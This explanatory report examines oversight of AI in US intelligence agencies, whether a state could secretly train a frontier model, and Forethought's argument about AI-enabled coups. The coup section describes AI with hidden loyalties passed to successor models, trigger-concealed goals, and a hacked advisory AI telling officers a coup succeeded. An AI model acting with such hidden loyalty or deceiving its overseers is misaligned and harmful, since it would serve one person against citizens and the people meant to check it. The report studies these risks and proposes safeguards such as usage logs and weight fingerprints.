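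Two former officials are more positive about the memorandum in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks it treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. He still wants Congress to put the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law, because the memorandum leaves open who decides what "lawful" means. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, sees more continuity than change in the policy itself, but questions whether people will trust this White House to carry it out.

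EPIC's criticism fits what the public can see. The unpublished policy might address some of it, because the White House asked for consistency, where appropriate, with the rules for civilian agencies. Those rules require testing, an impact assessment and human oversight for high-impact AI. But NSPM-11 states, as presidential orders routinely do, that it creates no enforceable rights, so a person whom an agency wrongly watched could not sue under it.

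### Who can look inside

The House and Senate intelligence committees have the broadest access. They can summon officials, read classified documents and recommend cuts to an agency's budget. Oversight may not get much tougher when Democrats, who won both chambers in November 2026, take control in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House committee, wants to renew Section 702 before the new Congress arrives. It calls him the intelligence community's "strongest ally" in Congress.

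Members of these committees who disagree with a secret practice can do little to inform voters about it unless they bargain for declassification. In April 2026, the Justice Department sent Congress a classified opinion from the surveillance court. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of Section 702, agreed to support a short extension of the law in return for a commitment on declassification from the committee's leaders, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026).

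Inspectors general are probably the best placed to read an AI system's logs, because they work inside the agencies and can demand records and interview staff. But President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The offices have kept working, and in October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general published a review of the FBI's Section 702 searches, which found that the "widespread" improper searches of a few years earlier appeared to have stopped. Inspectors general may still avoid some investigations for fear that an awkward finding would get them dismissed.

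The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the Section 702 programme every year. PCLOB reports that outside legal experts must now take part in these reviews, which helps because the court otherwise hears mainly from the government. But the court doesn't oversee collection under Executive Order 12333, purchased data or propaganda, so an agency could misuse a model in any of these areas without the court finding out.

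The privacy board is the weakest of these bodies at present. In 2025 Trump pushed out its three Democratic members, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. The board needs three members to conduct oversight business. Its staff can still publish some reports, but the one on Section 702 divided opinion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) found that the report made a strong case for renewing the law. In Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it a "BethCLOB report". The board replied that it produces professional reports under rules adopted while it had a quorum.

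Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A district judge ruled for them in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the ruling in July. In October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). James (2026) was still urging the court to protect the board in November 2026, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

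Even with all its seats filled, PCLOB could review only part of this work, because Congress limited it to measures against terrorism. It could examine a model that searches intercepted calls for terrorist plots, but probably not one that writes posts about a naval base. The board is also short of technical help. Its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that it used no AI covered by federal policy and did not expect to.

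### What would surface from a classified site?

OpenAI was able to expose the campaign against Sanae Takaichi within months because it had the user's prompts. On a classified network, the agency's security staff might see equivalent evidence, and an inspector general or a committee might learn of it later. The public would normally have to wait for a leak, a lawsuit or a declassified document.

Past cases give some idea of how long secret activities take to become public. The Defense Department's secret campaign against China's Sinovac vaccine began in 2020, and Reuters revealed it in 2024. A surveillance court opinion from April 2022 described improper FBI searches for people connected with the Capitol riot and the 2020 racial justice protests. The government released the opinion 13 months later. After outside researchers exposed covert military accounts in 2022, the Pentagon ordered a review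 of its online influence work. These cases came out, so the typical delay for all cases must be longer.

Companies also choose which cases to publish, and none of the campaigns that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described in the reports discussed earlier was American. Perhaps American agencies don't run such campaigns through ordinary accounts, or perhaps the companies are reluctant to expose a major customer. The reports are therefore a better check on foreign governments than on the American government, which hosts these models.

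A cleared employee or contractor who sees wrongdoing can lawfully report it to an inspector general, who can pass an urgent and credible complaint to the intelligence committees. This gives a developer's engineers a way to report misuse even though they can't tell a journalist. It works only if someone recognises the misuse and is willing to risk their career by reporting it.

### Europe's exclusions

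The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a state or a contractor runs them. Such systems are therefore exempt from its ban on AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, which could otherwise cover some propaganda. A French intelligence service, for example, could run a Mistral model on the Asgard supercomputer outside the act. If the police later used the same system to investigate ordinary crimes, the act would apply to that use. Mistral would still have to meet the act's rules for the models it sells on the open market.

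The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which the United States and Britain have signed, has similar exceptions. It does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although they accept that those activities must respect international human rights law and democratic processes.

European governments must still obey the European Convention on Human Rights. In a 2021 case against Britain, the European Court of Human Rights required safeguards at each stage of bulk interception and held that the intrusion grows as an agency moves from collecting messages to examining them. That principle suits language models, which can be used to examine messages, better than the American focus on collection does. But people can rarely challenge surveillance in court unless they know or strongly suspect that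 it happened.

### Would outside checks work?

Before staff use a model, governments could let cleared outside evaluators test whether it invents sources or helps a user who describes a plainly unlawful search. But a model that passes may later receive very different requests from staff. It is also hard for evaluators to be independent, because the government that runs the model can revoke their clearances, and courts seldom intervene. An evaluator working for Congress, perhaps through the Government Accountability Office, would be harder to exclude than one hired by the agency.

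A tamper-evident log would show whether anyone had altered the record of what users asked. The software computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, from each entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone later changes or deletes an entry, every hash after it stops matching. Each day the agency would send the latest 32-byte hash to an outside body. The hash doesn't reveal the questions, but an inspector who later got access to the full log could check the log against the hash held by the outside body.

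The log has no record of a second copy of the model that nobody connected to it, and it doesn't flag unlawful questions. In the earlier example, 10,000 analysts ask 500,000 questions a day. If one in 1,000 is unlawful, an inspector who reads 3,000 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only five are unlawful, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. So inspectors would have to search for warning signs, such as an employee who keeps asking about the same American, and they could use a model to do it.

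PCLOB reports that every FBI search for an American in Section 702 data now gets one review beforehand and two audits afterwards. That was practical for the 7,413 searches in 2025, about 20 a day, but would not be practical for half a million questions a day.

The agencies could more easily publish counts, as they already do for surveillance. By their count, FBI searches about Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024 before rising in 2025. CyberScoop found that supporters and critics of the 2024 reforms disagreed about how to interpret the numbers. A fall might mean fewer abuses, but it might also mean that staff are avoiding useful searches, which PCLOB suggests is a risk, or that they are finding the same messages with tools whose use isn't counted.

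What agencies count matters more with AI, because an instruction to profile everyone in a city would appear in the statistics as one question. Instead of questions, agencies should count the Americans whose records the model searched, the reports it drafted and the influence campaigns that used it. The number of campaigns is the most sensitive of these figures, but an adversary would learn little from a broad range such as "fewer than 50".

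Only Congress or the courts can make it unlawful to profile Americans from data an agency has bought, and none of the three proposals would change that. The log would probably help most, because it preserves evidence that a test before deployment or an annual total can't provide. The daily hash could go to the surveillance court or the intelligence committees. Sending it to the privacy board would achieve little until the board has enough members to act on what it finds.

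## Could a state build its own frontier model in secret, and what would that allow?

A large state could probably hide the training of one frontier model, but it would struggle to keep up with private developers afterwards. No public evidence shows that any state has tried, so most of what follows is speculative. Chips would be easier to get than methods and staff. About $700 million of equipment could do as much computing in 90 days as it took to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Some researchers fear that a few people who controlled much more advanced AI could use it to seize power, but a ruler could do part of what these researchers describe with a model bought from a company.

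### Calls for a state project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at every mental task. MeriTalk reports that this was the top recommendation of 32. The commission proposed paying AI, cloud and data-centre companies through long contracts, rather than the secret government laboratory the phrase suggests. Two years later, Congress has not openly funded such a programme. President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project in his order creating the Genesis Mission, but that mission is for scientific research and relies partly on companies' models.

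Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would start some kind of AI project by 2027 or 2028, because it would not leave such a powerful technology to a start-up. He thought the project might work through companies, much as the Pentagon works with arms makers. His deadline has not passed. The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies partly match that arrangement, but under them the government uses the companies' products and does not direct how they develop their models.

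In *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, the Chinese government merges the work of its leading developers in mid-2026 and starts concentrating their chips beside a nuclear power station. The leading American developer stays private but works more and more closely with the state. By December 2026 there was no public sign of the Chinese merger. The American part of the scenario has been more accurate, although several companies still compete for the lead. In November 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Larsen and Dean, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, proposed slowing AI development by asking companies, not governments, to move their chips to other work.

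### How many chips would it take?

Developers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ a second with 16-bit numbers, and in practice a training run might use 40 per cent of that. To do 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a state would need:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 32,000 would draw about 42 megawatts, or 45 with a small allowance for cooling, which is about as much as 37,000 American homes use. But 16,000 chips might be enough. According to the *Methodology* that the research group Epoch AI uses to track data centres, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

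A run of this size is close to the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The strongest models may have needed more. The last two rows of the table show guesses that Vladimir Nesov made in a LessWrong discussion of Kaplan's figure (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

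| Training run | Operations | H100s needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most Claude models of 2026** | Under 10²⁶ | Under 32,000 | Under 45 MW |
| **Claude Fable 5.0** (guess) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 96,000 | 135 MW |
| **Anthropic's next, larger model** (guess) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 480,000 | 675 MW |

Newer chips reduce these numbers. A Grace Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so about 180 racks could do 10²⁶ operations in 90 days while drawing about 21 megawatts. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimates that a rack costs about $3.9 million, including networking and storage but not a building, so 180 racks would cost about $700 million.

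The $9 billion that the spy agencies reportedly requested would buy about 2,300 racks at that price, or 166,000 chips, but some of the money would go to buildings and power supply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front. At that rate, $9 billion would pay for about 240 megawatts, enough for roughly 1,700 racks, or 125,000 chips. Even the earlier, more cautious estimate of 900 racks is five times what a run of 10²⁶ operations requires.

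The final training run is only part of the cost, because developers first test their ideas on many smaller models and some large runs fail. If all that took four times as much computing as the final run and had to be done in the same 90 days, the equipment would cost about $3.5 billion. The United States or China could afford that. However, the $9 billion was reportedly meant to run companies' models, and a budget large enough for a secret project does not show that one exists.

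### What chips can't buy

A state with enough chips would still have to learn how the best developers use theirs. Radar Digital gives an example from Kaplan's data. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's own index of abilities. Most of that gain presumably came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the developer rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in the first stage but scored lower on the index, at 137 to o3's 149.

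Developers guard these later methods closely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes even the curves that show progress in the first stage among the data that "labs rarely share". When outside evaluators studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the deleted details could help other developers. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. If so, a secret project that had not discovered or stolen them would need about three times as many chips.

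The state would also need people who can train a frontier model. Probably no more than a few thousand in the world have helped train one, and private companies pay them extremely well. Many are not citizens of the state that might want to hire them, and vetting takes time. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic for its facility clearance, and frontier models improve a lot in that time.

Secret data would not make up for this. Intercepted phone calls, like those Unit 8200 collects, can teach a model a dialect but would do little for its mathematics or programming. Companies learn from what hundreds of millions of users ask and which answers fail, while a secret model might have 10,000 users. A company can also sell access to one model to help pay for the next.

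A state could shorten the work by starting from published weights, stealing a developer's methods, compelling a company to help, or using a commercial model to do much of the research. The last of these is the most likely to make a secret project easier. If AI agents can soon do most of the work of AI researchers, a state with enough chips and a good commercial model will need far fewer people who know the methods, which also leaves fewer people who might reveal the project.

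The US government's behaviour suggests that it currently has no such model. If the Pentagon secretly had a model as good as Anthropic's, it would have had little reason to fight over the company's contract terms or to move its classified work to competitors. The chip shortage of spring 2026 also suggests this. The officials who complained about the shortage might not have known about a project in a separate compartment, but that project would have been competing with them for the same chips.

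### What would give it away?

Building and running a large data centre involves many people besides AI researchers, and any of them might reveal a secret project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, mentions technicians who install cooling and companies that sell hardware. Researchers can also reveal a project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. That clue would be weaker today because AI companies already don't publish most of their best work.

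A large enough data centre is hard to hide. Epoch AI identifies them by looking for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, then checking permits and company statements. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its staff searched satellite images for newly cleared land and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

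*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that such methods fail for sites below around 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. In the test behind this estimate, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The estimate rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

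At 21 to 45 megawatts, a site for a run of 10²⁶ operations is therefore big enough to find unless it is disguised. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips "cannot be ruled out". The power could come from a reactor like those on aircraft carriers, some of which generate over 100 megawatts, or the chips could sit inside a steelworks that already uses that much electricity. A state could also divide the run among several sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argued in March 2025 that each site would still be too big to keep secret. That argument is weaker now, because three sites of 7 megawatts each would fall below the satellite limit, although slow connections between them would leave the chips idle some of the time.

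Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what it is for. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and there must be many more by now. If one of them is on a military base, satellite images can't show whether it is training a secret model or doing routine work such as Army payroll.

Chip orders are easier to trace, because very few companies make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. They expect that researchers could trace all but about a million of the rest. A project with 32,000 chips would need only 3 per cent of that million. The US government could buy from Nvidia under secrecy rules and hide the price in a classified budget. China would have to use its own makers' chips or smuggle in American ones,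 and a smaller country would depend on suppliers that American intelligence probably watches.

### A project inside a company's data centres

A state could avoid most of these clues by using existing data centres. Epoch AI estimates that each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, can draw about 147 megawatts. A 45-megawatt run would use less than a third of one building's power and require no new construction or unusual chip order.

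Who uses a site is often secret even when the customer is another company. Epoch AI also estimates that its database covers 46 per cent (range 30 to 79 per cent) of the world's AI computing capacity. It has trouble analysing Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside. Amazon is also the main host of the American agencies' classified models, so some of the sites where a hidden American project would be easiest to arrange are among the hardest to analyse from above.

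If a state trained its model on a company's chips, the secret would depend on the company's staff. Engineers would notice a customer using thousands of chips for months, though they might not learn who it was. If the state also needed the company's training methods, company researchers would have to take part, and the result would be closer to a private model built under a secret contract than to a state-built one.

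Larsen and Dean's proposal might expose such an arrangement. They want AI companies to disclose what share of their computing goes to customers, research and other uses, with an independent auditor to check the figures. But their example includes 7 per cent of chips standing idle. In a company with two gigawatts of computing, that is 140 megawatts, enough for three simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations each. The auditor would have to check that those chips were really idle, and a government could refuse access on national security grounds.

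### How AI could help a few people seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out the main argument for fearing a state project. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as planning, hacking and weapons design, which was far beyond the models of April 2025. The argument has four premises:

1. Rulers need other people's help, and soldiers and officials who refuse illegal orders are a check on them.
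2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do those people's jobs, including, with robots, the jobs of soldiers.
3. Whoever controls the AI could make it loyal to one person, openly or in secret.
4. A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and so outmatch everyone else.

If all four conditions hold, a president, general or company chief could take power with very little human support, even in an established democracy, and then keep it without needing anyone's loyalty.

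An AI's open loyalty to a leader might arise from an ordinary dispute. If an army's AI is trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody has decided which comes first, it might follow an illegal order in a constitutional crisis because the order came from the commander-in-chief.

A model with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve everyone while secretly serving one person, such as the head of the AI project that built it. That person could tell the AI systems that do the project's research to train the next model this way. That model would do the same to its successor, and years later the army could buy a descendant that passes all the army's tests. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until a trigger appears. In 2025, though, such deception was basic and easy to discover, and building it into a major model unnoticed would have been very difficult.

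### Three objections

In most countries, rival agencies watch one another, and a plotter who controls one of them still faces the army, the police and the courts. Forethought replies that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces stood aside, and that plotters only have to make resistance look hopeless. In one of its scenarios, plotters hack an AI system that advises most officers, so that it tells them all at once that the coup has succeeded. This scenario is convincing only if the officers no longer call one another to check such reports.

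An AI model in a data centre also can't use **physical force**. Forethought gives two answers to this. The first, that armies will replace soldiers with robots and drones, is still a forecast. The second is that, even without robots, an elected leader could use AI to weaken courts, legislators and opponents through steps that each look legal. The second answer is better supported, because leaders have already done this without AI.

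Buying from many suppliers, as Forethought recommends, would make a hidden loyalty less dangerous to a government because one company's model could check another's. But if all the suppliers used a single developer's AI to write their systems, the same hidden loyalty could be in every one. The Pentagon's list of eight companies gives less protection than eight independent model developers would, since several of them mainly sell cloud computing or chips. Having many suppliers also doesn't protect citizens from their own ruler, who controls every copy.

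### A facility that combines surveillance and propaganda

Suppose a president wants to postpone an election and has a classified data centre that holds intercepted messages, purchased location records and several good models. In Forethought's version of this scenario, the leader wins landslides through "perfectly calibrated messaging" and targeted influence campaigns. The persuasion experiments described earlier give reasons to doubt that this would work, and a sealed model also can't interact with voters.

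Surveillance is a more realistic danger. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 to watch 16 million people, and any of them could have refused orders or leaked information. If AI models profiled the whole population, a small loyal team could search for the few hundred judges, officers, editors and election officials who might block the president, and for damaging information about each of them.

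Propaganda would matter most when aimed at these people. The president may be able to postpone the election without convincing the country that it's right, by convincing a general that the other generals have agreed to it or by frightening an editor into silence, as the Chinese police-linked campaign reportedly did to some of its targets. A model with access to the files could suggest which message would work on each person.

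The state wouldn't have to build its own model for any of this. A licensed or downloaded model on a sealed network could do much of it, and staff could fine-tune or replace a model that refused. The president needs a small team that controls the model, the files and the logs. The best safeguards therefore force more people to take part. Forethought proposes that several independent bodies review usage logs, and that models alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. On a sealed network, those alerts would have to reach someone the president couldn't dismiss.

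Forethought also suggests recording a digital fingerprint of each model's weights and keeping copies in several places. Inspectors could then tell whether staff had secretly altered the model. They would still need to know what changed each time the agency fine-tuned it for a legitimate purpose.

### Would state control be better than private control?

Forethought itself gives reasons to want a single government project. It could reduce racing between companies, spend more on safety and better protect the weights from foreign spies. Private control has its own dangers, and Forethought thinks leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to insert hidden loyalties. A state can also require clearances, search employees' bags and prosecute people who leak.

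States have a mixed record on security, however. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, penetrated the original Manhattan Project, and in 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Putting all frontier development in one place would also give thieves a single target. The case for state security is stronger when the alternative is a start-up with open offices than when it is a company that already meets the strictest security standard.

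How accountable a government project is, compared with a company's, depends on whether it is secret. Voters can remove a government that runs a project badly, and legislators can question its managers, but only if they know the project exists. METR could at least tell the public that Anthropic had removed evidence from its report, and describe what kind. An inspector of a classified project would probably commit a crime by doing the same. Cleared legislators could still oversee the project, but like existing oversight bodies, they could tell voters little about what they found.

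Locking the model away makes it harder to steal but also harder to supervise. Forethought argues against centralising AI development unless that is needed to reduce other risks. If a government centralises it anyway, Forethought wants legislators, courts and preferably allied countries to oversee the project, several organisations to sell access to its models, and no single official to have too much control. A government could meet those conditions while keeping the weights and methods secret, but it would have to admit that the project exists.
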